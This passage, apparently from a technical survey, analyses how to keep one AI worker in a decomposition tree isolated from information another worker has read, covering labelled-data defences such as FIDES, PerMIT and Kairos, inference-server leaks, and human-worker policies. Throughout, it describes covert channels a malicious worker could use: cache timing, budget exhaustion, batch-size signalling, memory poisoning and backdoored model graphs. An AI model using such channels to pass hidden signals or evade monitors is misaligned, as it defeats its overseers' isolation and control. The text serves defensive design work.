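Patchwork had no budgets, but Ought considered how to add them. Workers might see only the nearest power of ten, or the number might be hidden behind a pointer, so that more contexts would be identical and the system could reuse earlier work. Rounding would also reduce the information leaked through returned budgets. With a starting budget of 10⁹, the root would see one of about ten values, which carry little more than three bits.

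### FIDES: labels that decide what to hide

In a pointer design, somebody has to decide which pointers each worker may open. Some newer systems work this out from labels attached to the data.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives each piece of data two labels. An integrity label records whether the source is trusted. A confidentiality label can list who may read the data. When the system combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both pieces are, and only readers on both lists may read it. For example, if nodes 1 and 3 may read the abstract and nodes 2 and 3 may read the tables, only node 3 may read a text derived from both.

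The planner, the model that chooses each step, has a context with a label of its own. FIDES uses that label to decide what the planner sees:

1. A tool returns some data, and FIDES checks the label on each field.
2. If adding a field would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Otherwise the planner reads the field.
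3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool unopened. It can also open it, in which case the context takes on the more restrictive label.
4. To learn something about a variable without opening it, the planner can send it to an isolated model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable.
5. Before each tool call, fixed code checks the labels against a policy.

In step 4, the planner can limit the isolated model's answer to a form such as yes or no. FIDES records that form in the label, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text but block a paragraph. In CaMeL, by contrast, the planner writes the whole program before it receives any data.

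Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They removed attacks that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful. The completion rates below were measured without attacks and averaged over AgentDojo's four environments.

| Planner | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary planner, with checks | 0 | 42% |
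| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped the attacks, and hiding data let the planner finish more work under those checks. FIDES's lead over the ordinary planner with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model. But with GPT-4o, the ordinary planner with checks completed 73% of the travel tasks and FIDES completed 41%, because many travel tools were allowed to run on untrusted data and GPT-4o handled variables badly.

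The zero result depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every field the attacks used. In a real deployment, whoever writes the labelling code has to work out which fields an attacker could use. *A2M* (2026) tested a defence modelled on FIDES against other attacks and found that it reduced their success without eliminating it.

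#### Explicit secrecy

FIDES also promises less than node 2's isolation guarantee requires. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Take any sequence of steps the system might run, and let *g* be its effect on stored data. For every pair of starting states *d* and *d′*:

> if *d* and *d′* have the same public data, then *g*(*d*) and *g*(*d′*) have the same public data

This prevents the steps from copying a secret into public data. It doesn't prevent the secret from determining which steps the system runs.

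FIDES could therefore allow the same kind of leak as the CaMeL plan that chose between a leading and a neutral question. If both questions are stored in variables with public labels, a policy that checks only the question's label will allow either one, because neither text came from the abstract.

A stricter policy could also check the label of the context in which the planner chose the call. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive for general use, because it would ban almost every public action after the agent has read a secret. Node 2 needs only one such ban, on questions from a root that has read anything derived from the abstract.

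### Agent libOS: labels that follow messages between workers

*Agent libOS* comes closer to enforcing that ban. Its labels follow data through tool results, memory and messages between workers. When a context combines several items, the runtime gives it the highest sensitivity and the lowest integrity found among them. It never drops an item's label merely because the model seems not to have used that item.

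Each worker can also have a "receive domain", which limits the data it may receive from others. If node 2's domain excluded data derived from the abstract, the runtime would refuse to send node 2 any question the root wrote after reading node 1's answer. The root couldn't get around this by sending the question through another worker, because the question would keep its labels.

For each call to a model, the runtime records which stored items it included or left out, and why. An item may be missing because the worker lacked permission or because the context was full. For each included item, the record also shows whether the runtime copied it exactly, compacted it or cut it short. An auditor could later use these records to look for the abstract in node 2's context, but the records don't block anything.

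The paper is unusually thorough about what it trusts. Besides the human operator, its TCB includes:

- the runtime's own managers and the host code that connects them
- the issuers, add-on modules, outside providers and provider policies that the host has accepted
- the Python interpreter, the storage system and the host operating system
- any administrator with direct access to the database
- the graphical interface and all the software it depends on, if somebody turns it on

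Model output, code that agents write, repository files and data from remote services are outside the trusted computing base (TCB). Nobody could completely analyse everything inside it, so this TCB fails Anderson's third requirement. The paper does not claim a general noninterference theorem.

The runtime's hierarchical budgets could undermine isolation in a tree, because a worker's spending also counts against its ancestors. A malicious node 1 could use up the root's budget whenever the abstract reports a benefit, leaving too little to run node 2. To prevent this, the designer would have to set aside node 2's share before node 1 starts.

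### CONTINUITY: checking that labels survive

Labels are useful only if they last until somebody checks them. A tree may pass text through a retriever, a memory store, a format converter and an assembler, each written by different people. If the converter turns labelled passages into one plain string, the assembler can't tell which sentence came from the abstract.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, call this kind of failure "security-context discontinuity". One of their theorems gives the basic reason for it. Let *E* be a labelled request, let *q* be a step that drops a field, and let *D* be a later decision that depends on that field. Then there are two requests for which:

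> *q*(*E*) = *q*(*E′*), but *D*(*E*) ≠ *D*(*E′*)

The later component receives the same input in both cases, but the correct decisions differ. Unless it can recover the missing field from a source it can authenticate, it must either refuse both requests or risk accepting the wrong one.

Signatures alone don't solve this. In one example, a gateway approves a payment to a merchant's alias, and the next component replaces the alias with an attacker's account number. That component's signature is valid, but it shows only who made the change.

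In CONTINUITY, each stage signs a receipt that ties its output to its input. A verifier then works out which fields changed and rejects each change unless the rules for that stage permit it and a separate trusted issuer has vouched for the old and new values together. It also rejects any step that widens permissions or makes untrusted data look more trusted. Zheng and Yang prove that, under these rules, summarising, translating or storing data cannot create permission that nobody granted.

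Zheng and Yang tested 32 types of fault in four settings, for a total of 2,560 simulated attacks. None caused a harmful effect against the full system, but 65.6% did when the system checked only at the gateway and at the final action. The full system also completed all 700 legitimate tasks, and checking a request typically took about 4 milliseconds. Zheng and Yang designed the faults themselves, and the tests involved no language model. The results show that the program enforces its rules, but not how often real attacks would succeed.

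CONTINUITY controls actions in the outside world, so applying it to node 2 would mean treating "deliver this text to node 2" as an action. This would still leave a gap at the assembler, because CONTINUITY checks a signed list of the items shown to the model but relies on the surrounding software to ensure that the list covers every byte. If that software leaves text off the list, the text can reach the model unchecked, which the "always invoked" requirement is meant to prevent.

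### When a model chooses the material

Fixed code can check a label, but many assemblers also use a model to find relevant passages, summarise long documents or compress old conversation. That model is part of the assembler, and it is also part of the TCB for any guarantee about material it has read.

Suppose a model reads the whole trial report and prepares the tables for node 2. Even if it never quotes the abstract, it can leave out tables that contradict the claim. With eight tables, its choice among the 2⁸ possible selections can carry up to eight bits. If it sends all eight in an order it chooses, the order can carry about 15 bits (log₂ 8! ≈ 15.3). A summary in the model's own words is not limited to so few bits.

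Isolating the summariser doesn't remove this problem. FIDES can have a model with no tools summarise emails, and keep the summary away from the planner. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could still contain an instruction to return an empty summary. The sequence of tool calls would be safe, but the recipient would get a false summary.

They also mention a method for giving a model's answer a less restrictive label. It finds the messages that influenced the answer, generates a new answer from those alone, and bases the new label on their labels. This preserves more useful work than carrying every label forward. But if the component that selects the messages has read the abstract, its selection can depend on the abstract, and the new label would not reflect that.

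Whether a model belongs in the TCB for node 2's isolation depends on what it has read. If fixed code separates the tables first, a summariser that receives only the tables can stay outside the TCB, however badly it summarises them.

| How the assembler prepares the tables | What can depend on the abstract | Is a model trusted for isolation? |
|---|---|---|
| Code copies every element marked as a table | Nothing | No |
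| Code copies the first 20 pages of the report, then removes the abstract | Which tables fit | No, but the guarantee fails anyway |
| A model summarises tables that code has already separated | Nothing | No |
| A model reads the whole report and selects tables | The selection and its order | **Yes** |
| A model reads the whole report and writes a summary | Anything in the summary | **Yes** |

The second row shows that a fixed rule can still be unsafe. A longer abstract pushes later tables past page 20, so the abstract's length affects what node 2 reads even though the code follows its specification. To prevent this, the rule has to depend only on the tables.

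Even a good fixed rule can copy too little or too much. Code that copies only marked tables will miss a result that the report gives in a sentence, and it will copy a caption that repeats the abstract's claim. Node 2 then reads the claim it was meant not to see. This doesn't break the guarantee, because the caption belongs to the tables and stays the same when somebody swaps the abstract.

Dividing the selection into smaller questions can recover some of a model's judgement. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, Ought described checking whether a trial was double-blind. One subquestion is which paragraphs relate to placebos, and a worker has to look across the whole paper to answer it. A later subquestion is whether a particular paragraph states that there was a placebo, which a worker can answer from that paragraph alone.

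The assembler for node 2 could use only questions of the narrower form. It would show each table to a separate worker, ask whether that table reports the main outcome, and pass on the tables that got a yes. Those workers can stay outside the TCB because none has read the abstract. However, they may miss a table that can only be understood alongside another. The designer shouldn't run the same procedure on every passage in the report, because the worker that receives the abstract could answer yes, and the assembler would then pass the abstract to node 2.

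## Memory, caches, tools and the inference server

Even if the context assembler gives node 2 only its question and the tables, the abstract's claims could reach node 2 through a notebook, disk or processor that it shares with node 1. A diagram of the tree doesn't show these routes because workers don't send questions or answers along them.

### Reused answers

An answer cache saves workers' answers so that the tree doesn't repeat work. Suppose nodes 1 and 2 each send a helper the question "What happened to the main outcome?" Node 1 sends its question first, and its helper reads the abstract and returns "Heart attacks fell by 30%." If the cache stores this answer under the wording of the question, node 2 will receive it too.

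The cache can avoid this by indexing each answer by everything the helper read. Node 2's helper would read the tables and not the abstract, so the cache would find no match and the helper would write a new answer.

When both helpers read the same text, node 2 can safely receive an answer that node 1 requested, provided node 1 could not influence which answer the cache kept. If node 1 can request retries and the cache keeps the latest answer, a malicious node 1 can choose what node 2 reads by retrying until the helper produces it. A cache that keeps the first answer prevents this.

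Node 2 must also not be able to tell a stored answer from a new one. Otherwise node 1 could signal to node 2 by asking an agreed question only when the abstract reports a benefit. Node 2 could then ask the same question and learn one bit from whether the reply came unusually fast or used none of its budget. To prevent this, the cache can impose the same delay and deduct the same amount from the budget whether or not the answer is stored, or the designer can give each branch its own cache.

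### PerMIT and labelled memory

A memory store is harder to control because workers choose what to write in it, and their notes can remain long after the task ends. An attack called Trojan Hippo plants text in an agent's memory during one session, and the text takes effect in a later one. *PerMIT* reports tests on undefended agents that searched their memory for relevant passages. The attack succeeded 80% of the time against Kimi-K2.5, 20% against GPT-5.4 and never against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

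PerMIT's defence gives every stored item a label that depends on the item's source and never on its content:

| Label | Source of the item | Can the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|
| T | The user typed it | Yes |
| U | It came from a tool, from pasted text or from a summary of such material | No |
| C | The user approved a copy of an untrusted item | Yes |
| PC | The agent wrote it | Yes |
| CC | Enough other users approved it | Yes |

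The agent receives each untrusted item as a handle, much like a pointer that has not been dereferenced. A second model with no tools can search the untrusted items, but the agent receives its results as handles too. Before the agent reads an item or passes it to a tool, a confirmation screen shows the exact text and its source. Approval creates a new item labelled C, and the original stays untrusted.

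Two theorems describe what this achieves. Action integrity covers sensitive tools, meaning those that can affect the outside world. Every value the agent gives such a tool is one the user typed, or one the user approved, character for character, for that tool.

Reasoning integrity compares two runs, *ρ₁* and *ρ₂*, whose untrusted memory may differ in any way. The user's typing and the random choices are the same in both. Write DT(*ρ*) for everything the confirmation screens showed and every decision made there, and *B*(*ρ*) for the agent's observable behaviour. Then:

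> DT(*ρ₁*) = DT(*ρ₂*) ⇒ *B*(*ρ₁*) = *B*(*ρ₂*)

Untrusted memory can affect the agent only by changing what appears on the confirmation screens or what the user decides there. This is noninterference with one deliberate exception, so planted text can still do harm if the user approves it.

The attacker in this model controls the content, length and number of untrusted items, including tools' error messages. It doesn't control what the user types, how the system assigns labels, or what the user decides. PerMIT lists the following parts in its trusted computing base (TCB):

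- the channel that distinguishes typed text from pasted text and tool output
- the list of tools, and which of them count as sensitive
- the program that carries out memory operations
- the code that draws the confirmation screen
- the log of what the screen showed

Action integrity also assumes that users approve only what they intend to approve, which makes the user a trusted part as well.

The proof checker Lean has verified both theorems for a single user, and that work exposed points in the specification that needed correcting. The results about sharing approved items among users have written proofs that have not been machine-checked. Nobody has proved that the running program matches the model, and the model leaves out timing. In the Trojan Hippo tests, no attack succeeded when a language model made the gate's decisions, and attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time when the gate approved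 everything.

PerMIT wouldn't isolate node 2 if the whole tree used one store. Its labels record whether the agent may rely on a piece of text, not which branch wrote it. Node 1 has to read the abstract, so somebody approves it, and the approved copy gets the label C. Node 1 then writes a note about the claim, and the note gets the label PC. PerMIT's rules allow node 2 to read both. The designer needs a separate readable store for each branch, and the code that fills node 2's store must take nothing from the abstract.

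PerMIT is still a good guide to the small leaks in a memory store. It numbers trusted and untrusted items separately, so adding untrusted items doesn't change the next trusted item's number. It also gives the same reply whether a search fails or finds nothing. Without such precautions, node 2 could infer how much node 1 had written from a gap in the numbering or an unusual error message.

### Tools and the boundary around an agent

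Tools give workers many places to leave information for each other. Node 1 can write the claim to a file that node 2 opens, or post it on a website that node 2 visits. Even with read-only web access, node 1 can send a signal by loading a page that displays a count of its visitors. The OpenAI agents described earlier communicated through a service intended only for downloading software.

Web access also creates a problem that the isolation guarantee doesn't cover. If a journal has published the trial, node 2 can find the abstract online. Swapping the abstract in the tree's copy of the report doesn't change the online version, so the guarantee still holds even if node 2 has read the claim there. The designer can avoid this by giving node 2 no web access, or only a fixed set of saved pages.

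*Kairos* puts its monitor around the whole agent instead of around each tool. The agent runs in a small virtual machine whose only exits are a file channel, a network channel and a terminal. A file write looks the same to the monitor whether it came from a file tool or from a script the agent wrote. The agent therefore can't avoid a check by switching to the command line, as some coding assistants could. Kairos makes three guarantees:

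1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. If the monitor refuses an effect, nobody outside ever observes it.

The second guarantee lets the monitor wait for more evidence. Suppose a coding agent is following a set-up guide, and one step is to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate guides include this step, so Kairos applies the change to a temporary copy of the project and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves a version, the hook runs and tries to send a private key to a stranger. The policy blocks the transfer, and a separate model or person reviewing the held change discards the hook.

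On the AgentDojo benchmark, Kairos reduced successful attacks on a GPT-4.1 agent from 47.0% to 2.7%. With Kairos and no attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, compared with 82.7% when undefended. Completion fell to 42.7% when the monitor refused everything its policy could not approve outright. These results depend on good decisions about what to release. The three guarantees hold regardless of those decisions, even if the agent is fully malicious, as long as the machine has no other exits and the isolation layer, host and monitor work correctly.

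All three guarantees can hold even if node 2 reads the claim. Kairos treats the agent's model, tools, memory and processes as one unit. If the whole tree runs in one virtual machine, node 1 can write the claim to a temporary file and node 2 can read it. The monitor doesn't check this exchange, because nothing leaves the machine.

The designer can give each branch its own virtual machine, so anything passing between branches has to cross a boundary. The monitor should then block every file sent from node 1's branch to node 2's, instead of searching them for the claim. Kairos tracks data by matching text, so it would miss a claim that node 1 had reworded.

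The separate machines would still use the same model. Kairos logs traffic to the model provider but always releases it, because it treats this channel as internal to the agent. It assumes the provider doesn't collude with the attacker, and an operator can drop that assumption by running the model inside the virtual machine. Even with an honest provider, one request can affect another on the provider's server.

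### How a server shares work between requests

A server that receives a prompt first processes all of it and stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token. It then writes the reply one token at a time, using the stored results. Running a large model is expensive, so servers and models use several methods to save work:

- **Batching:** the server runs several requests through the model together.
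- **Prompt caching:** if a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server reuses the keys and values for that part.
- **Expert routing:** a mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

The isolation guarantee covers the text that node 2 receives, but its proof also treats each worker as a function of its own context. The server has to make that true. Let *C* be a worker's context and *A* its answer, and let *r* and *r′* be any two sets of other requests on the server. For every context *c* and answer *y*, we need:

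> Pr(*A* = *y* | *C* = *c*, *r*) = Pr(*A* = *y* | *C* = *c*, *r′*)

If this fails, node 2's text can depend on the abstract even though no worker has passed anything on. Suppose the root is writing node 2's question while node 1 reads the abstract on the same server. If node 1's request can change the root's output, it can change the wording of that question.

### Requests that change each other's answers

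The most common effect comes from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Servers split long sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers, and sometimes a different word, depending on how many other requests the server is handling. According to Thinking Machines Lab, this is the main reason answers vary even when the server always picks the most likely token. Yuan, Li and colleagues found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that batch size and the number and version of the processors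 can change responses significantly, especially in reasoning models.

Node 1 could change the batch size by calling many helpers whenever the abstract reports a benefit. This would break the equality above, even though it would be a poor way to send a message because its effect on another worker's answer is hard to predict.

The remedy is to use batch-invariant programs, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Willison (2025) noted that Thinking Machines Lab's versions made the model Qwen3-8B deterministic on vLLM, a widely used inference server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, another server, built on the same work.

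Expert routing can let the content of one request affect another. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) studied models in which each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch. Suppose a batch contains two tokens from each of two requests, and each of two experts has room for two tokens. If both tokens from the first request go to expert 1, the second request's tokens can't use it. An attacker can write a prompt that fills particular experts and thereby changes the model's output for another user.

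The simplest version of this scheme assigns tokens in batch order, so a request's position in the batch matters. When the experimenters placed the targeted request first, their attack caused no errors. The problem arises when an expert's limit is smaller than the number of tokens in the batch, so a server can prevent it by giving every expert room for the whole batch.

A more recent example involves quantization, which saves memory and time by rounding a model's numbers to a coarse scale. Some servers set one scale for the whole batch, based on its largest and smallest values, so one user's text affects how the server rounds the numbers computed from another's. *Quantamination* (2026) used this to recover between 99.6% and 100% of the tokens in a victim's text. The attacker needed only to share a batch with the victim and see the probability of the model's top-ranked token. Setting a separate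 scale for each token removes the leak, and many servers already do this.

#### Checking a model for leaks within a batch

Someone can also build a leak into a model on purpose. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) altered models so that a prompt starting with a secret phrase returned another user's output. To the model's graph, which defines the operations it performs, they added a few operations that copy memory from one place in the batch to another. When nodes 1 and 2 share a batch, the TCB has to include that graph.

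They also wrote a checker that can prove a graph safe before anyone uses it. It works as follows:

1. It gives each user's input a number and gives the weights a neutral label.
2. It follows the labels through every operation. For each value, it keeps only the lowest and highest user numbers that could have influenced that value.
3. When an operation combines two values, the result takes the lower of the two minimums and the higher of the two maximums.
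4. At the end, each output's minimum and maximum must both equal the number of the user who should receive it.

For example, a value labelled (2, 2) depends on user 2 alone. Combining it with a value labelled (5, 5) gives (2, 5), which shows that more than one user influenced the result. No later operation can narrow that range, so a leak can't disappear from the labels. Keeping two numbers instead of a full list of users makes the check fast enough to finish within 30 minutes, even for the most complex models tested.

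Of 1,680 model files from a public collection, the checker proved 361 free of leaks, found leaks in 269, and reached no verdict on the rest. The leaks came from quantization with one scale for the whole batch and appeared accidental.

This comes closer to the complete analysis Anderson demanded than most evidence about inference servers, but it covers only part of the server. Each proof applies to one fixed set of input sizes and assumes that the software for batching, compiling and caching works correctly. It doesn't cover timing, or rounding differences caused by batch size, because those differences come from how the server carries out the operations and not from the graph.

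### Prompt caches and timing

Prompt caching mainly changes how long a request takes. When the server can reuse a stored prompt, the first token of the reply arrives sooner, so someone can send a guessed text, time the reply, and work out whether another user recently sent the same text.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They timed prompts that matched 95% of a recent prompt from another account, and compared them with random prompts. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of those shared a cache among all their customers. At least five providers made changes after learning of the results.

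Most providers now keep a separate cache for each account or organisation, which stops strangers from testing each other's prompts, but a gateway can undo this separation. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, normally uses its own account for all its users, so they can end up sharing a cache. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three providers through OpenRouter in late 2025 and found sharing between its users at all three. The evidence was strong for Groq and Fireworks, but only 4.8% of the tests at OpenAI showed sharing. Fahey found no sharing between accounts when users went to the providers directly or supplied their own keys, so the providers had separated their accounts correctly.

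A decomposition tree usually does the same thing, because all its workers run under one account. Node 2 could then test whether node 1 has sent a particular text, if node 2 can send prompts and see either how long they take or how many tokens came from the cache. If node 1 is malicious, node 2 doesn't have to guess the abstract. Node 1 can send one agreed text if the abstract reports a benefit and another if it doesn't, and node 2 can check which one is in the cache.

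A model call with no tools has no clock, but other parts of the tree can put timing information in its context. If the router stops slow calls and tells the worker that a helper timed out, the worker's context depends on how busy the server was.

#### Salts and hidden hits

A server can separate workers with a salt, an extra value that forms part of each cache entry's key. Two requests can share an entry only if they have the same salt. vLLM and SGLang let an operator set a new salt for every request, but then no request can reuse another's cache entries.

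Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, tried to keep the savings by sharing one cache and hiding its effects. Their system estimates when a request's first token would have arrived without the stored text, and holds the token back until then. It also adjusts the reported token counts and the bill. On one workload, it kept 98% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing, while giving each account a separate cache kept 95%. The system doesn't address small numerical differences that reusing a prompt may cause in the output.

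Hiding how long one reply takes isn't always enough. A second paper by Sun and Xiao, *Where the Savings Go* (2026), showed that every request queued behind a cached one also finishes earlier. Servers process their queue in steps of a fixed size, so an attacker can send short requests just before and after a guessed text and count how many steps they take. With realistic traffic on one vLLM server at up to half its capacity, a single test was right about 99% of the time for texts of at least 256 tokens, a length many abstracts exceed.

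They also proved that any defence that stops customers from detecting leakage must also deny them any speed-up from text that other accounts sent, because a noticeable speed-up is itself a signal. The provider can still keep the savings.

These results are compatible because *Isonomy* is meant for services where customers can't detect each other's load. On the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services, Sun and Xiao could not detect a nearby prompt of about 100,000 tokens using short requests. A tree that runs on its operator's own server can't rely on that much other traffic to hide its load.

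One salt per branch is probably the best choice for such a tree. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of requests that may trust one another, set by whichever layer knows where the boundaries are. Here, the context assembler could set the salts. Workers in the same branch could still reuse each other's prompts, but node 2 could not find node 1's prompts in the cache. Salts don't stop node 1 from sending signals by making the server busy.

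If node 2's branch finishes before anything derived from the abstract enters the server, none of these effects, including those from batching, can occur within one run. The tree takes longer because the branches can no longer run in parallel. An earlier run on the same report could still have left entries in the cache, which providers keep for about five minutes to 24 hours.

#### Protecting the server itself

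The stored keys and values also need protection from tampering. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (*AgenTEE*, 2026) point out that altering them could change a model's behaviour without changing the visible prompt. Their system for phones and similar devices runs the agent, the inference engine and outside applications in separate virtual machines, which the hardware protects from the operating system. It slowed a prototype by less than 5.15%. The design requires trust in the hardware and about 27,000 lines of firmware, instead of a hypervisor of about 300,000 lines.

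This protects the engine from other software on the device, but it doesn't separate two requests inside the engine, just as Kairos doesn't separate two workers inside its boundary. Like seL4's proofs, it also doesn't cover attacks that exploit processor timing.

### Weights as shared memory

A model's weights normally stay the same while a tree runs, so they can't carry anything from node 1 to node 2. If the operator fine-tunes the model between runs, training it further on transcripts of what earlier workers read and wrote, the weights can carry information from those workers into later runs.

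Suppose the operator trains the model on transcripts from a thousand trial reports, including node 1's. A journal then corrects the tables in one of those reports, and the tree checks that report again. The new node 2 receives only its question and the corrected tables, as the guarantee requires. But the model has already trained on the report's abstract and may remember the claim.

The guarantee never covered what a model remembers from its original training, but here the tree itself has created the memory. Any worker whose transcript enters the training data can write to this memory, and it can influence every later worker that uses the model. A malicious node 1 could fill its answers with text intended to influence workers months later. Küchler and colleagues' checker labels the weights neutral, but that label would no longer be accurate, because the weights would depend on what earlier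 users had sent.

Keeping the weights fixed avoids the problem. If the operator wants to improve the model, it is safer to train a separate one for node 2's role, using only transcripts from node 2's branch. If isolation held in the earlier runs, nothing in those transcripts depends on an abstract, so the new weights won't depend on one either.

The operator has to be careful about which transcripts to keep. If they keep only those from runs in which node 3 found that the tables supported the claim, then whether a transcript is kept depends on the abstract, and the model can learn something about the claims from the selection. The same effect appears in Schneider's argument, where removing some runs made a harmless question informative.

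### Shared state and its remedies

The table lists each kind of shared state, the guarantee it threatens and a remedy. "Text isolation" means the abstract doesn't affect what node 2 reads. "Answer isolation" means a worker's answer depends only on its own context.

| Shared state | Guarantee at risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cache | Text isolation | File answers under the full context, keep the first answer, and hide whether it is new |
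| Memory store | Text isolation | Give each branch its own readable store |
| Files, including temporary ones | Text isolation | Give each branch its own virtual machine and block transfers to node 2 |
| Web access | Text isolation, and node 2's ignorance of the published claim | Remove it, or supply a fixed set of saved pages |
| Batch size | Answer isolation | Use batch-invariant programs |
| Limits on experts | Answer isolation | Give every expert room for the whole batch |
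| Quantization scale | Answer isolation | Set a separate scale for each token |
| Model graph | Answer isolation | Check the graph before use, for every input size |
| Prompt cache | Text isolation, if node 2 can see times or token counts | Use one salt for each branch and hide those figures |
| Server load | Text isolation, if delays or time-outs reach node 2 | Finish node 2's branch first |
| Fine-tuned weights | Answer isolation between runs | Keep the weights fixed, or train node 2's model only on its own branch |

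## Human workers and human operators

People can take part in a tree as workers or operators. A human worker answers one of the questions, as the participants in Ought's experiments did. A human operator writes the rules about who reads what, approves exceptions, or runs the machines. If the worker at node 2 learns only what the interface shows them, node 2 stays isolated even if they are careless or malicious. But an operator who rewords node 2's question after reading the abstract breaks that isolation.

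The isolation proof treats a worker as a function from a context to an output. A model call fits this description well because the system can start every call from the same weights and an empty context, but a person starts with everything they have read and heard. When node 2 is a person, *C₂* must therefore include anything they have learned from the tree's copy of the abstract, whether or not it came through the interface.

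### What a person brings to the next question

A human worker's memory can't be cleared between questions. Someone who answers node 1's question in the morning and node 2's in the afternoon will already know the claim when they read the tables, even if the context assembler shows them the right text both times. They resemble a model that the operator has fine-tuned on node 1's transcript.

People also talk to each other. *Taking A HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) examines 437 comments by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. The workers worried most that employers would unfairly reject finished work, and they protected themselves partly by sharing information with other workers. A tree that pays people for answers may give them the same reason to share information, even if none of them is malicious.

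Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, explained why access controls can't solve this problem. Suppose Jane Doe works on two projects, and logs in as JDoe.Red for one and JDoe.Blue for the other. The computer can prevent any program she runs as JDoe.Red from opening Blue's files, which protects her from software with hidden harmful functions. But Jane remembers both projects and can tell someone about them over the telephone. Sandhu concluded that an organisation has to trust its people not to pass on what they know. In a tree, access controls can restrict a model call in the same way as one of Jane's programs, but a human worker has to be trusted, as Jane does.

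The designer can avoid relying on that trust by running node 2 first, before anyone has read the abstract and could pass on what it says. If the nodes run in parallel, the guarantee holds only if the people who have read the abstract keep quiet about it or have no contact with node 2's worker.

### Assigning people to questions

Whoever assigns a person to node 2 also determines what prior knowledge that person brings to the question. The assignment of people to questions and the record of what each person has read therefore both belong in the trusted computing base (TCB).

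Financial firms have a similar problem. An analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this rule into a mathematical model. The model groups competing companies into a "conflict of interest class" and lets each analyst read the files of at most one company in each class. A new analyst can choose any oil company, but after opening its files can't open another oil company's. Banks are in a different class, so the analyst can still open one bank's files.

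To enforce this, the system keeps a grid, *N*, with a row for each person and a column for each file. *N*(*u*, *x*) is true if person *u* has opened file *x*. A fixed list of permissions would not be enough. If an analyst falls ill, the manager can't tell from such a list whether a colleague may take over, because that depends on which files the colleague has already opened.

The trial-report tree needs only a one-way version of the rule. Let *S* contain the abstract and everything derived from it. Then:

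> Person *u* may answer node 2's question only if *N*(*u*, *x*) is false for every *x* in *S*.

Someone who has finished node 2's question can then answer node 1's, as long as they are never asked to try node 2's again.

Brewer and Nash also proved that if the largest class has *n* companies, their rule requires at least *n* analysts to cover them all. Treating the abstract and the tables as competitors would therefore require two people. Under the one-way rule, one person is enough if they read the tables first.

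The minimum may not be enough in practice, because people can choose badly. Brewer and Nash imagined five analysts who each cover a different car company but have all chosen Oil Company A, so nobody can open Oil Company B's files. In a tree, a malicious node 1 could cause this on purpose. Whenever the abstract reports a benefit, node 1 could send the abstract to one helper after another until nobody is left who may answer node 2's question. Whether anyone answers that question would then depend on the abstract, which breaks the guarantee. The designer can prevent this by reserving a person for node 2 before node 1 starts.

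Brewer and Nash's model restricts writing as well as reading, to stop an analyst from copying one client's secrets into another client's files. Sandhu objected that an analyst who had read two clients' files could then write nothing at all. Under the same rule, node 3 could not write its verdict, since it reads answers drawn from both the abstract and the tables. It is enough to control where the verdict goes and keep it from reaching node 2.

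The grid records only what people open on the computer, so somebody who read the published trial last year looks like a suitable worker for node 2. This doesn't break the isolation guarantee, just as a claim found on the web doesn't, but the worker already knows what the abstract says. The operator can ask whether the worker recognises the trial, but has to rely on an honest answer.

### What operators can break

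A TCB enforces whatever settings its operators choose, including bad ones. *Guidelines for Writing Trusted Facility Manuals*, US guidance on documentation for secure systems, requires a manual that explains how to configure the system, run it, and avoid compromising the TCB by misusing administrative functions. A tree's operators could use a similar manual, which would tell them, for instance, to finish labelling a report's files before anyone writes node 2's question.

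A less obvious risk is that an operator's approvals can leak information. Suppose node 2 can't find the main outcome and asks for an appendix. An operator who has read the abstract might agree more readily when it reports a benefit, so each decision can carry one bit about the abstract to node 2. An operator who hasn't read the abstract should handle these requests, so the rule about who may work on node 2 has to cover operators too.

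Operators also need to know that the request on their screen is genuine. Some secure systems have a "trusted path", a direct channel between a person and the TCB that other software can't imitate. Without one, a worker that controls part of the screen could show the operator a harmless request and submit a different one.

The designer can reduce the damage each operator could do. Brewer and Nash discuss a rule from Clark and Wilson's model that grants permission for a particular combination of user, program and data. Under such a rule, an operator could be allowed to restart node 2's server but not to edit node 2's question. Whoever grants these permissions is still trusted.

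### Security amplification

Controlling who reads what doesn't protect a worker from the text they are supposed to read. A clever argument might persuade a person to sabotage the tree, just as planted instructions can take over a model. Adding more people doesn't help if the same argument persuades all of them.

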